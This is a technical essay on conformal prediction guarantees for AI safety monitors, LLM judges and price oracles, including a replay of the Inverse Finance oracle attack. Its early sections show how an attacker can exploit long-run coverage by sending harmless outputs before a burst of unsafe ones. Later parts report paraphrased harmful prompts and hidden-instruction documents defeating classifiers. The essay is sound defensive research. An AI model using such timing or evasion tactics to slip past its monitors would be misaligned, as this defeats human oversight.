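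In practice the method often does better than the theorem guarantees. Gibbs and Candès tested it on forecasts of stock volatility, measuring coverage over 500-day trading windows. With the adaptive method, coverage stayed within the range that chance alone would produce, while with a fixed level it swung far from 90% for some stocks, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. On *Green SARC*'s long conversations, adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.02 brought coverage back from 98.8% to 90.0%. Neither test included an adversary trying to defeat the method.

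### What a long-run average allows

The theorem doesn't limit when the misses occur. Suppose an attacker can choose what a monitor checks, and the monitor uses γ = 0.005. The attacker first sends 800 easy, harmless outputs. All are hits, and they raise the working level from 0.1 to 0.5. The attacker then sends unsafe outputs that the monitor misjudges more confidently than it did any calibration example. Each miss lowers the level by only 0.0045, so the monitor can miss 112 of them in a row before the level drops below zero and the sets include every label. Over all 912 outputs the error rate is 12.3%, well within the bound. By sending more harmless outputs first, the attacker can cause up to a little over 220 misses in a row.

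A larger γ would shorten the burst but make the level vary more in quiet periods. If an operator runs several monitors, one new jailbreak can cause a burst in all of them at once, even though each still meets its own long-run target.

A method can meet a 90% coverage target without looking at the outputs. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) point out in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* that it can return every label on 90% of rounds and no label on the other 10%. A monitor that answered "safe or unsafe" nine times out of ten and "neither" the tenth would have 90% coverage, but its answers wouldn't help anyone tell safe outputs from unsafe ones.

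Adaptive conformal inference isn't as bad, but it occasionally does something similar. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves this for a version that moves the score cut-off directly. Even if the data never drift and the model never changes, a constant step size will infinitely often produce a cut-off so low that the sets are certain to miss the true answer, and infinitely often one so high that they are certain to contain it.

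Some weakness of this kind is unavoidable, because if conditions can shift arbitrarily and without warning, past outputs carry no information about the next one. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the guarantees for milder departures from exchangeability then no longer apply, leaving only the weaker guarantee of coverage on average over the stream.

### Smaller steps and shorter windows

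Angelopoulos and colleagues' remedy is to let the steps shrink. Their cut-off q follows the rule

q(t+1) = q(t) + η(t)(err(t) − α),

with a step size η(t) that falls over time, for instance as t^(−0.6). If the data are stable, the cut-off settles on the right value, and coverage approaches 90% at each moment rather than only on average. The long-run guarantee still holds for any sequence, but it takes much longer to mean anything. With scores between 0 and 1, a constant step of 0.005 guarantees an error rate within one percentage point of the target after about 20,000 outputs. With steps of t^(−0.6), the same guarantee takes about 566,000.

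Small steps also slow the response when conditions change. An operator who suspects a shift can reset the steps to a larger size, and the long-run error still converges to the target if resets are rare enough and the steps don't shrink too fast between them. This would suit an announced model update, but the operator would have to detect an unannounced one before resetting.

In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) study how much stability a monitor must give up to keep its long-run average on target. They require the gap between the error rate and α to stay within a limit that shrinks in proportion to T^(−r). When r is at most ½, some method satisfies this limit on every sequence and, on stable data, also has coverage at each moment about as accurate as ordinary calibration, but no method does both when r is larger.

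A perfectly calibrated monitor with a 10% error rate makes about a million errors in ten million outputs, give or take 950 by chance. Adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.005 has r = 1, and its total can differ from a million by at most 181, so it has to keep enlarging and shrinking its sets to cancel out chance variation. Gui and colleagues' method uses ordinary calibration and overrides it only when the error count is about to break the limit. For most operators, a limit with r = ½ seems better, since a tighter average doesn't protect against a burst of errors.

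Other repairs target bursts directly. Gibbs and Candès's follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), adapts the step size to the shifts. According to *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), coverage then holds over every time window of a chosen length if the scores vary smoothly enough, but the long-run average is somewhat biased. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) extends the approach to windows of all lengths at once.

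Many of these later theorems bound regret, which is how much worse a method's cut-offs did than the best fixed cut-off chosen in hindsight. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction* notes that, in general, low regret doesn't imply correct coverage, or the reverse. An operator should check whether a theorem bounds regret or coverage error before using it as a safety argument.

### Multivalid prediction

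Bastani and colleagues keep the guarantee for arbitrary sequences but make it harder to satisfy with trivial prediction sets. Their method, multivalid prediction, groups rounds into bands by the cut-off used and requires coverage close to the target within each band. Alternating full and empty sets then fails, because coverage is 100% in one band and 0% in the other.

The operator can also name groups of inputs, which may overlap, such as emails in French or requests involving payments. Coverage must be close to the target for each combination of group and band. If a combination has come up n times, the gap is of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. This is nearly the best possible, since chance alone would produce a gap of that order.

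This rules out a monitor that reaches 90% by being reliable in English and unreliable in French. But it takes many labels. Ten separate groups and 20 bands make 200 combinations, and holding each to within five percentage points takes roughly 400 labelled outputs, or 80,000 in all if they are evenly spread. The operator must also think of the groups in advance and define them using information available to the monitor. "Unsafe outputs" can't be a group, because the monitor's job is to decide which outputs are unsafe. Coverage within each true class therefore needs a different method.

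Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, show that this stronger coverage corresponds to low swap regret. A method has low swap regret if, for each cut-off it used, replacing that cut-off with any other one every time it was used would have helped little. They also extend adaptive conformal inference to several groups, which gives an operator group guarantees with an update almost as simple as the original.

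None of this guarantees coverage at a particular moment, as *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) stresses. The paper gets closer to such a guarantee by assuming some structure in how the data arise instead of allowing arbitrary sequences. Lai and Raskutti (2026), in *Online Localized Conformal Prediction*, instead let the cut-off depend on the input, so that easy inputs get narrower sets than hard ones, but their guarantee is still for the long run. The 2025 and 2026 results make the sets more informative and clarify the trade-offs, but no guarantee for a single moment holds against an attacker who can choose both what to send and when.

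### Guarantees for a single AI judge

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) offers a guarantee of the ordinary, fixed kind for language-model judges that decide which of two replies is better. Such judges often favor whichever reply they see first, so SCOPE asks each question in both orders and averages the probabilities. If the average is too close to 50%, the judge abstains. The aim is that at most a share α of the remaining verdicts are wrong.

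SCOPE chooses its cut-off by keeping a running score on labelled examples. At α = 0.1, each correct verdict adds 0.1 and each wrong one subtracts 0.9. The method picks the loosest cut-off that leaves a score of at least 1, so that the score would stay above zero even if the next verdict were wrong. A cut-off that yields 100 verdicts on the labelled examples can therefore include at most nine errors.

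Badshah and colleagues tested four judges on three benchmarks, each with 1,000 random splits into calibration and test data. Between 9.7% and 9.9% of the verdicts were wrong, just under the 10% target. But Qwen2.5-7B gave a verdict on only 24.6% of the questions in MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot replies, while Qwen2.5-32B gave a verdict on 98.3% of the questions in RewardBench, which is easier.

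Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that if a judge's error rate μ is above the target α, any method must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the inputs. Qwen2.5-7B was wrong on 26.2% of the MT-Bench questions when it answered all of them, so it had to abstain on at least 18%. It abstained on 75% because its uncertainty poorly predicts which verdicts are wrong. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) recovers some of the lost verdicts by sending uncertain cases to a second round in which the judge can look up evidence. The method's error rate stayed at or below the target in every configuration tested.

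A safety filter has to limit missed attacks, but many hosted models return only a verdict, with no score to calibrate. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) adjust the judge's instructions instead. In their simpler method, they generate 20 candidate prompts and run each on labelled attacks that were not used to write them. They use the number of attacks each prompt misses to compute an upper confidence bound on its true miss rate. They discard every prompt whose bound is above the target and, from the rest, pick the one that lets through the largest number of harmless inputs. The chosen prompt's true miss rate is within the target with probability at least 90% over the draw of the labelled attacks.

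The margin for error depends heavily on the number of labelled attacks. At a 10% target, a prompt may miss about 67 of 903 attacks, or 7.4%, but only 5 of 149, or 3.4%. The simpler method found no acceptable prompt in four of twelve settings. A second method, which rewrites prompts in response to limited feedback from the certification step, found one in all twelve. These are its results with gpt-5.4-mini as the judge, on documents that may contain hidden instructions:

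| Target miss rate | Attacks missed in the test | Harmless documents passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 78% |
| 20% | 14% | 85% |
| 30% | 18% | 89% |

Jawad and colleagues also re-split the data 50 times, with gpt-4o-mini as the judge and targets of 20% and 30%. The method once failed to certify a prompt, and every prompt it did certify met its target in the test.

These are good results, but in both studies the calibration and test examples came from the same shuffled pool, which makes them exchangeable by design. Jawad and colleagues warn that a change in the attacks, the users or the judge model can void the certificate. An attacker who keeps trying can also void it. They tested this by letting an attacker send up to 100 variants of each of 30 attacks. The prompt certified at 10% let through at most 7% of the attacks, against 80% for two prompts written by ordinary optimizers. This is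 encouraging for such a small test, but the certificate doesn't cover repeated attempts.

### The same monitors under shift

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested how changed inputs affect the coverage of four safety classifiers, which started at 88% to 91.5%. On paraphrased harmful prompts, coverage fell to 39.5% for the best classifier and to 17.5% for Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety model. However, the calibration examples were all safe and the later ones were all unsafe. Because both the wording and the class changed, the drop can't be attributed to drift alone.

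A standard way to restore coverage after drift is to give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. This did almost nothing for three of the four classifiers, because the program that estimates resemblance could tell old inputs from new ones perfectly and so gave every old example the same minimum weight. Compressing the classifiers' internal representations to 32 numbers first made old and new inputs harder to tell apart, which made the weights useful. On a collection of real jailbreaks, this raised Llama Guard's coverage from 55.5% to 88.5%.

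Reweighting can't help when the model's behavior changes but the inputs look the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested language models on questions while putting them under conversational pressure to conform. Coverage collapsed for three of four models, even with a separate calibration for each. The questions hadn't changed, so the weights stayed equal. Calibrating on conversations with the same pressure restored coverage to 90.0% and cut the rate of acting on a wrong answer from 12.1% to 2.6%, but an operator can do this only for kinds of pressure already seen. Robustness also doesn't carry over from one model to another. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), some ways of scoring factual claims withstood a change of data with Qwen3-4B but failed with Llama-3.2-3B.

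Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, compared adaptive conformal inference with their own method on a safety monitor under a shift of this kind. The monitor sorts prompts into one safe class and 13 classes of risk. They trained it only on ordinary prompts, and its accuracy fell from 78.5% on those to 59.1% on adversarial rewrites. Adaptive conformal inference saw every true label, while their method saw about 5% of them. Both could still reach high coverage on the rewrites, but only with larger sets than on ordinary prompts. At 72% coverage, their method's sets listed three of the 14 classes on average.

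A list of three possible risks may still be useful to a reviewer, but a monitor that only distinguishes safe from unsafe has only one larger set to output, "can't tell". Keeping coverage on target under drift produces more of these outputs, which means more false blocks if the gateway blocks them and more misses if it passes them.

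## A combined guarantee, built and tested on price oracles

ACon², Park and colleagues' method for price oracles, gives each price feed its own prediction set and adapts the set's calibration to allow for drift. It then combines the sets by a vote that allows for corrupted feeds.

### From feeds to a consensus set

Suppose a lending contract gets the dollar price of ether from K markets. For each market, ACon² runs a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity from noisy measurements, which predicts the next price as a bell curve. The market's prediction set is the interval of prices where the curve is above a cut-off. Multivalid prediction adjusts the cut-off after each new price, though any method with a long-run guarantee would also work.

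The consensus set contains every price that lies in at least K − β of the K intervals. In practice, ACon² also fills any gaps between those prices, as Marzullo's algorithm does. For example, with β = 1, the intervals 0 to 2, 1 to 4 and 3 to 5 give the range 1 to 4, even though prices between 2 and 3 lie in only one interval. Filling the gaps makes the set a little larger, which can't reduce coverage.

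If no price gets enough votes, the consensus set is empty. Park and colleagues treat this as "I don't know" and as a sign that an assumption has failed, because either the attacker controls more than β feeds or prices on the honest markets have diverged. A contract could refuse to lend when the set is empty. When it isn't, the contract could value collateral at the lowest price in the set and use the set's width to judge how uncertain the price is. An empty set still counts as a miss, since it doesn't contain the true price.

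### The theorem

Suppose that, over T rounds, feed k's interval misses the feed's own next price at an average rate of at most α_k + ε_k, where ε_k shrinks as T grows. The theorem is that the consensus set then misses the true price at an average rate of at most

(α₁ + … + α_K) + (ε₁ + … + ε_K),

however prices move and whichever β feeds the attacker picks in each round.

The argument is easiest to see with K = 3 and β = 1, where the attacker controls, for example, the third feed. The first interval misses the true price with probability at most α₁ and the second with probability at most α₂. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of them misses is at most α₁ + α₂, however the two misses are correlated. If neither misses, the true price has the two votes it needs, whatever the third feed reports.

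The theorem also adds α₃ because nobody knows which feed the attacker controls. If the attacker always controlled the same feed, the sum of the two largest of the three rates would be enough. But all three rates are needed if the attacker can switch between feeds, because a long-run guarantee allows all of a feed's misses to fall in rounds when that feed is honest.

An operator who wants a total error rate of α therefore allows each of the K feeds an error rate of α/K. For a total of 1% with three feeds, each interval needs 99.67% coverage. Adding a feed widens every interval, even if the new feed is good.

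The theorem holds for any β. At β = K a price needs no votes, so the set contains every price. Coverage limits how often the set leaves out the true price, but not how many false ones it includes. To stop corrupted feeds from adding a price on their own, K − β must be larger than β, which is the familiar condition K ≥ 2β + 1. Park and colleagues set β to half of K, rounded down, because this keeps the sets reasonably small and assumes only that most feeds are honest. For odd K, this is the largest β that satisfies the condition. For even K, it is one too many. With two feeds and β = 1, for example, a price needs only one vote, so a corrupted feed can add any price.

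As with the trusted gateway, the budget can be this large because a single contract applies the rule. *Self-Stabilizing Replicated State Machine Coping with Byzantine and Recurring Transient Faults* (2025) describes a price oracle whose participants must instead agree among themselves on every reported value before taking the median. That oracle tolerates corruption in fewer than a third of its participants.

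The ε terms vanish eventually, but very slowly in the version that Park and colleagues tested. Their bound for multivalid prediction depends on the number of bands, and they used 100. After a year of one-minute prices, the bound on ε for a single feed is still about 2, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound also requires a learning rate of about 0.08 at that number of bands, while the tests used a rate of 5. Adaptive conformal inference would give a much tighter bound. With γ = 0.005, ε is about 200/T per feed, so three feeds with a total target of 1% would miss at most 1.11% of the time over the same year. The theorem is valid, but it gave no useful guarantee for the tests below, so the case for the tested version rests on how it performed.

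### Four assumptions

Nobody observes the true price of ether, so each feed's interval is based only on that feed's own reports. The theorem therefore assumes that an honest feed's next price has the same distribution as the true price. Park and colleagues justify this by arbitrage, the practice of buying where a price is low and selling where it is high. If three markets quote ether at $1,000, $1,001 and $1,200, traders buy in the first two and sell in the third until the quotes are close together, at perhaps $1,066, $1,070 and $1,068.

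This works well for heavily traded currencies and badly for small ones. It also takes time, and the lending attack on ether described earlier can run as a single transaction, which leaves no time for arbitrage. Park and colleagues' practical remedy is to widen every interval by a fixed margin. They also suggest a weaker assumption, that each feed's distribution stays within some distance of the true one, but applying it would require knowing something about the true distribution. For sources that really do differ, *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) takes the union of their prediction sets, which is valid for each source's distribution. The union can be large even when every source is honest, and one corrupted source could make it unlimited.

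The second assumption is that, given past prices, the feeds' next prices are independent of each other and of the true price. This is doubtful, since the same news moves every market. But little depends on this assumption, because a union bound holds even if the misses are correlated.

The operator must also know β, or at least an upper limit on it. An overestimate only makes the result less precise, but the theorem no longer applies if the estimate is too low. Setting a safe limit is harder when one market can distort another's price, because an attacker who pays to corrupt one feed may corrupt two.

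Finally, each feed must supply a label in every round, both to vote and to update its interval. This is easy for prices, since the label is the next quote. If a feed goes offline, the operator can count it as corrupted, and the theorem still holds as long as missing and corrupted feeds together number at most β. With three feeds, a single outage reaches that limit, so the theorem then holds only if neither of the other two is corrupted.

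### A year of ether prices

The first test used the price of ether in dollars on Uniswap, Coinbase and Binance, once a minute throughout 2021, with a total target error of 1%. The data contained no known attack, so the test covered drift but not corruption. The error rate stayed near or below the target for roughly the first 200,000 minutes. An abrupt price change then raised it slightly, and it recovered over time. The consensus sets were about $40 wide on average, and with three feeds 0.01% of them were empty, or about 50 minutes in the year.

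The sets were wider with two feeds, because β = 1 includes any price that either feed supports. Park and colleagues also tried fixed intervals of one standard deviation around the Kalman filter's prediction. These almost never missed, but they were too wide to be useful, so the adaptive cut-off clearly helped.

To count misses, they needed a true price, and they used the median of the feeds in its place. This is reasonable for three large markets that track each other closely, but it works poorly during an attack. If most feeds are distorted, the median is distorted too, and the method scores well for agreeing with it.

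Park and colleagues also ran ACon² on a private copy of the Ethereum network with simulated traders, an arbitrageur and an attacker. Over five random runs for each setting, the average error rate stayed around or below its target and fell further below as K grew. On the real network, at February 2022 fees, updating three feeds and reading the consensus set would have cost $96.80, most of it for the updates, compared with $4.78 for an ordinary trade. Each of the three traders would pay about $31, and the user of the consensus price would pay $4.50.

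### The Inverse Finance attack

The second test replayed a real theft. Inverse Finance ran a lending service that accepted its own small token, INV, as collateral. On 2 April 2022 an attacker spent 500 ether on about 1,700 INV on the exchange SushiSwap, where few people traded the token. The company's own account, *INV Price Manipulation Incident* (Patb, 2022), reports that the lending service's oracle briefly valued one INV at $20,926. The attacker posted INV as collateral, borrowed ether, bitcoin and other tokens against it, and never repaid the loan. CoinDesk (2022) gives the company's figure of $15.6 million stolen, while CertiK's *Inverse Finance 02 April 2022* (2022) estimates about $14.5 million.

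The company's oracle did have a defense. It used a time-weighted average, which averages the price over a window so that a brief spike has little effect. But the window was far too short, and the average soon equalled the manipulated price. *Ormer* (2024), a later oracle design for a single exchange, also uses a window of prices, but it assumes an explicit budget for the attacker, who can manipulate at most β of the prices within a window.

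Park and colleagues replayed the attack with three feeds and β = 1. The table gives prices in INV per ether, so an overpriced INV appears as a low number:

| Time (UTC) | SushiSwap | Uniswap | Coinbase | Median | Time-weighted average | Consensus set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:03:50 | 9.37 | 9.18 | 9.14 | 9.18 | 8.85 | 8.91 to 9.64 |
| 11:04:00 | 0.17 | 9.18 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 8.86 | 8.91 to 9.45 |
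| 11:04:10 | 4.60 | 5.30 | 9.00 | 5.30 | 0.17 | empty |
| 11:04:20 | 4.60 | 5.30 | 9.00 | 5.30 | 0.17 | 5.03 to 5.11 |
| 11:04:30 | 4.60 | 5.30 | 9.00 | 5.30 | 0.33 | 5.03 to 5.11 |

When the SushiSwap price collapsed at 11:04:00, the other two intervals still overlapped and the consensus set barely moved. Ten seconds later, the three intervals did not overlap and the set was empty. CertiK puts the exploit at 11:04:09, so a contract that used ACon² and refused to lend on an empty set would probably have stopped the theft as it happened.

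But the attacker would only have had to wait another ten seconds. By 11:04:20 the intervals for SushiSwap and Uniswap overlapped again, at a price that overvalued INV. Even the cautious end of the set, 5.11 INV per ether, valued INV at 76% more than its Coinbase price. A contract lending two thirds of the collateral's value would have lent $117 against every $100 of INV at the Coinbase price. This error is much smaller than the 54-fold error in the company's own oracle, but an attacker could still have profited if moving the market cost little enough.

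Trading between SushiSwap and Uniswap had evidently spread the distortion, since their prices moved toward each other within ten seconds. Patb reports that the attacker used spam transactions to remove the usual opportunities for arbitrage, and that no arbitrage took place between exchanges like Coinbase and SushiSwap. Arbitrage can bring markets to the same price even when that price is wrong. Here the two small markets met at a wrong price while Coinbase's price stayed where it was, so two of the three feeds were distorted when the budget allowed for only one.

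The attack also narrowed the consensus set from 0.73 to 0.08, because two intervals that barely overlap have a small intersection. A contract that used the width to judge uncertainty would have treated the wrong price as more certain than the earlier, correct one. No feed was quoting a price inside the new set, which ran from 5.03 to 5.11. The set also missed the median, so these rounds count as errors even under Park and colleagues' lenient scoring.

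The plain median did about as well as ACon² here. It was also right at 11:04:00 and wrong from 11:04:10 onward. ACon² added only the one empty set, a warning that lasted about ten seconds. The warning could be valuable if the contract stopped all lending until someone had investigated, but not if lending resumed as soon as the set was no longer empty.

The replay also covers only one attack, and the INV market fit the theorem poorly. Arbitrage there was so weak that Park and colleagues widened the intervals by the difference between the highest and lowest of the first prices. About 0.3% of the sets were empty, thirty times the share for ether.

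### Voting without an attacker

Statisticians had already studied majority votes among prediction sets that all come from honest sources. Cherubin (2018), in *Majority vote ensembles of conformal predictors*, calculated the error of such a vote for independent predictors and bounded it for correlated ones. Gasparin and Ramdas (2024), in *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote*, give a general version. If each set has coverage 1 − α, the majority set has coverage of at least 1 − 2α, whatever the dependence between the sets.

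*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a short proof. On average, at most a fraction α of the sets miss the true label. The majority set misses it only when at least half of the sets do. This can happen at most 2α of the time, because otherwise the average fraction would exceed α.

For an odd number of sets, the limit is slightly lower, 2αK/(K + 1), which is 1.5α for three sets. This limit cannot be improved, because the misses can coincide so that whenever any set misses, exactly a bare majority of the sets miss. A separate question is whether some other rule would always do at least as well as a majority vote, and *Data-light Uncertainty Set Merging with Admissibility* (2024) describes this as unstudied.

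With three feeds and β = 1, ACon² uses the same rule, since two votes out of three is a majority. It adds an analysis that allows for an attacker and for drift. Gasparin and Ramdas also allow for "malevolent" members, but only by giving each set its own error rate and averaging the rates. If two sets miss 1% of the time and a corrupted third always misses, the average error is 34%, and their result guarantees coverage of only 32%. Counting votes guarantees at least 98%, because both honest sets contain the true label at least that often.

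Without an attacker, the comparison goes the other way, because Park and colleagues' bound grows with the number of feeds, while Gasparin and Ramdas's never exceeds twice the error of one set. Combining the two arguments shows that an operator who allows for more corruption than occurs gets some protection against honest mistakes. With five feeds, Park and colleagues' default is β = 2, so a price needs three votes. Suppose each feed has an error rate of 0.2%, for a total of 1%. If only one feed is actually corrupted, the true price drops out of the consensus set only when at least two honest intervals miss it in the same round. Each miss by the consensus set therefore requires two honest misses, which halves the bound to 0.5%.

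### Calibrating the group as a whole

*Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (Dubey, Guha and Huo, 2026) avoids adding up error rates. In its setting, K nodes each search their own collection of documents and score the possible answers to a question, giving lower scores to more plausible ones. A trusted hub combines the scores and returns a set of answers. Up to β of the nodes may report anything, both during calibration and afterwards. Earlier methods for such networks protected only the calibration step.

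The hub first sends every node the same calibration questions. Any group of at least K − β nodes might be the honest ones, so for each such group the hub averages the members' scores on these questions and computes an ordinary conformal cut-off for that average. It keeps an answer if at least one group's average score for the answer is within that group's cut-off.

One of these groups consists of exactly the honest nodes. Its prediction set has coverage 1 − α by the usual ranking argument, and the final set contains it, so the final set has coverage 1 − α too. The guarantee doesn't weaken as K grows, because the method calibrates one average instead of K separate sets.

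Requiring each group to use its own cut-off can change which answers are kept. In Dubey and colleagues' example, 16 nodes, at most two of them corrupted, consider which of four materials conducts electricity. Two nodes report a score of 0.8 on every calibration question, and the other 14 report 0. For wood, the two report 0.9 and the rest 0.1. A method that mixes groups could take its cut-off from a group of 14 that includes the two high scorers, which gives 0.114. It could then take its score for wood from the 14 other nodes, which gives 0.1, and keep wood because that score is below the cut-off. But every node scores wood 0.1 higher than it scored the calibration questions, so wood is above the cut-off in every group, and the stricter method drops it.

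A cautious budget therefore adds few extra answers. In simulations where the corrupted nodes always sent the largest possible score, raising the budget from two nodes to six added about a fifth of an answer per question, compared with one answer for the simplest rule that mixes groups. On real question-answering tasks, two of the 16 nodes reported low scores during calibration and high ones afterwards. The target was to cover the correct answer 90% of the time. Plain averaging covered it only 55% to 86% of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark, while the new method stayed at about 90% or slightly above.

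Nodes may also fail at random, with no fixed limit on how many. The guarantee then weakens by at most the probability that more than β of them fail. For 16 nodes that fail independently, each with a 1% to 10% chance of failing, a budget β of two to five keeps this probability at or below 1%.

The method's main limitation is that it assumes exchangeable questions, so it doesn't allow for drift. It also assumes that the same nodes stay honest throughout. If the attacker moves between nodes from one question to the next, Dubey and colleagues recommend the simplest rule instead, which keeps its guarantee but returns larger sets. ACon² allows for both drift and a moving attacker, but its bound is looser and it relies on the assumption about arbitrage.

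In principle, an operator could make the newer method handle drift by running adaptive conformal inference on each group's average score and keeping every label that at least one group's set contains. As long as the same nodes stay honest, one group is entirely honest, so the long-run error would be at most α plus a term that shrinks to zero, without adding up errors across nodes. The sets might be large, because corrupted nodes can distort the cut-offs of every group they belong to. The operator would also need a trusted label after each round, whereas ACon² uses each market's next quote.

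## The same guarantee for safe and unsafe verdicts

A set that contains the true price of ether 99% of the time is useful whatever the price is. The same guarantee can be worthless for a safe-or-unsafe verdict. If one output in 1,000 is unsafe, a monitor that calls everything safe has 99.9% coverage while missing every unsafe output. Five such monitors would always agree, so no voting rule could help.

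Under ordinary calibration, a monitor can meet its error target while missing every unsafe output. Suppose an operator calibrates a monitor with α = 1% on 10,000 randomly chosen outputs, about ten of which are unsafe. The prediction sets may leave out the true label for about 100 outputs, which could include all ten unsafe ones. More generally, if a share p of outputs is unsafe, the target limits the miss rate among them only to α/p, which is no limit when p is less than α.

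Real classifiers can fail in this way too. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova (2026), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*, checked synthetic passport photos against 14 requirements, such as open eyes and no sunglasses. With one cut-off for both compliant and non-compliant photos, the prediction set contained the true label about 90% of the time overall, but only 37% of the time for photos with posterization, a fault that breaks smooth shading into bands. Separate cut-offs raised the 37% to 89%. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) reports the same failure and fix in the computer search for new drugs.

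### A cut-off for each class

The fix, called class-conditional or Mondrian calibration, runs split conformal prediction separately for each class. Suppose an operator wants a monitor's prediction set to omit "unsafe" for at most 2% of unsafe outputs, and "safe" for at most 1% of safe ones. With 99 unsafe examples, 100 × 0.98 = 98, so the cut-off is the 98th smallest score, which is the second largest. If that score is 0.7, the set includes "unsafe" whenever the monitor gives it a probability of at least 0.3. With 199 safe examples, 200 × 0.99 = 198, so the cut-off is again the second largest score. If that score is 0.6, the set includes "safe" whenever the monitor gives it a probability of at least 0.4.

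An output that the monitor rates less than 30% likely to be unsafe then gets the set {safe}. One rated more than 60% likely gets {unsafe}, and anything in between gets both labels. With a more accurate monitor, the set may include "unsafe" only from 70% upward and "safe" only up to 40%, so outputs between 40% and 70% get an empty set.

*Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) notes that coverage within every class implies coverage overall, but not the reverse. Class-conditional coverage doesn't depend on the base rate. If a wave of attacks raises the share of unsafe outputs from one in 1,000 to one in ten, and the attacks resemble the unsafe calibration examples, the guarantees on both error rates still hold, because each cut-off depends on only one class.

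Each class needs enough examples of its own. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) explains that if a class has fewer than 1/α − 1 examples, the cut-off is infinite and every set contains that label. A 2% miss rate therefore requires at least 49 unsafe examples. If one in 1,000 outputs is unsafe, an operator would have to label about 49,000 random outputs to find that many, so collecting attacks on purpose is more practical.

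In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) calibrate a monitor on malicious conversations alone. The monitor stops a conversation when a running safety score falls too low, and the guarantee limits the share of attacks that succeed. They point out that this is much stronger than a guarantee about a random conversation, which may well be harmless. Attackers may change tactics from turn to turn, since only whole conversations have to be exchangeable. But new attackers must resemble those who produced the calibration data, as they would if both were drawn at random from the same pool of red teamers (people hired to attack a model).

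Bista and colleagues calibrated their email filter on the opposite class, using only emails confirmed to be legitimate. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee how much phishing the filter catches. A monitor that must answer yes or no has a single cut-off, so an operator can set only one of the two error rates and must accept the other. To set both, the operator must let the monitor answer "can't tell".

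### A bound for any threshold

Suppose for now that every monitor answers yes or no, and that each honest monitor misses at most a share a of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags at most a share b of safe ones. (Here a and b are rates, not counts as in the threshold formula for fooled monitors.) The two bounds below are an original derivation, not a published result. They need only Markov's inequality, by which a count that averages c reaches n or more at most c/n of the time.

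Take an unsafe output. In the worst case all β corrupted monitors approve it, so it passes if at most m − 1 of the K − β honest monitors flag it. At least K − β − m + 1 honest monitors must therefore miss it. The average number that do is at most (K − β)a, so

probability that an unsafe output passes ≤ (K − β)a / (K − β − m + 1).

For a safe output, the worst case is that all β corrupted monitors flag it. The gateway then blocks it if at least m − β honest monitors also flag it, so

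probability that a safe output is blocked ≤ (K − β)b / (m − β).

Both denominators are positive when m runs from β + 1 to K − β. Those are the same thresholds that the counting rule allowed when honest monitors never erred, but now each has an error rate. Here are the bounds for five monitors, one of them corrupted, with a = 2% and b = 1%, next to the rates that would result if the honest monitors erred independently:

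| Flags needed to block (m) | Misses, at most | Misses if independent | False blocks, at most | False blocks if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7% | 0.003% | 4% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 4% | 0.23% | 2% | 0.06% |
| 4 | 8% | 7.8% | 1.3% | 0.0004% |

The 4% miss rate at m = 3 can occur if the honest monitors miss in two pairs, as in the earlier example, with each pair missing a separate 2% of unsafe outputs. At m = 2, in the worst case the honest monitors miss in threes, with each of the four possible trios missing a separate 0.67% of unsafe outputs. Each monitor belongs to three trios and so misses 2%, while the group misses 2.7%. The bounds can't be improved without assuming something about how the monitors' errors coincide.

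At m = 4, one miss by an honest monitor is enough to let an unsafe output through, so having independent errors makes little difference. The bound is 8%, and the independent rate is 7.8%. At m = 3, it takes two misses, and the worst case is 17 times the independent rate. Where real monitors fall between the independent rate and the worst case depends on how their errors correlate, which only experiments can show.

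With one corrupted monitor and a majority rule, the worst-case bound on the miss rate stays at 2a for any odd number of monitors from three up. If the errors were independent, the miss rate would fall from 4.0% with three monitors to 0.23% with five and 0.015% with seven. The benefit of adding two monitors therefore comes from their independence, and in the worst case there is no benefit if they share the others' blind spots.

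Base rates matter again when an operator chooses m. If one of 1,000 outputs is unsafe, a false-block rate of 2% means the gateway blocks about 20 safe outputs and at most one unsafe one. With independent errors, it would block fewer than one safe output per 1,000.

An operator who wants to keep the group's miss rate to 1% at m = 3 needs each monitor to miss at most 0.5%, which takes at least 199 unsafe examples for calibration. At m = 4, each monitor can miss at most 0.25%, which takes at least 399. All the monitors can use the same examples, because the bound holds however their errors depend on each other.

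Sometimes an operator knows only how likely each monitor is to be corrupted. Dubey and colleagues' argument for random failures also applies here, so the bound rises by at most the probability that more than β monitors are corrupted. If each of five monitors independently has a 2% chance of being corrupted, two or more are corrupted 0.4% of the time, and the 4% bound becomes 4.4%. This assumes that honest monitors keep the same error rates no matter which others are corrupted.

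### An attacker who switches monitors

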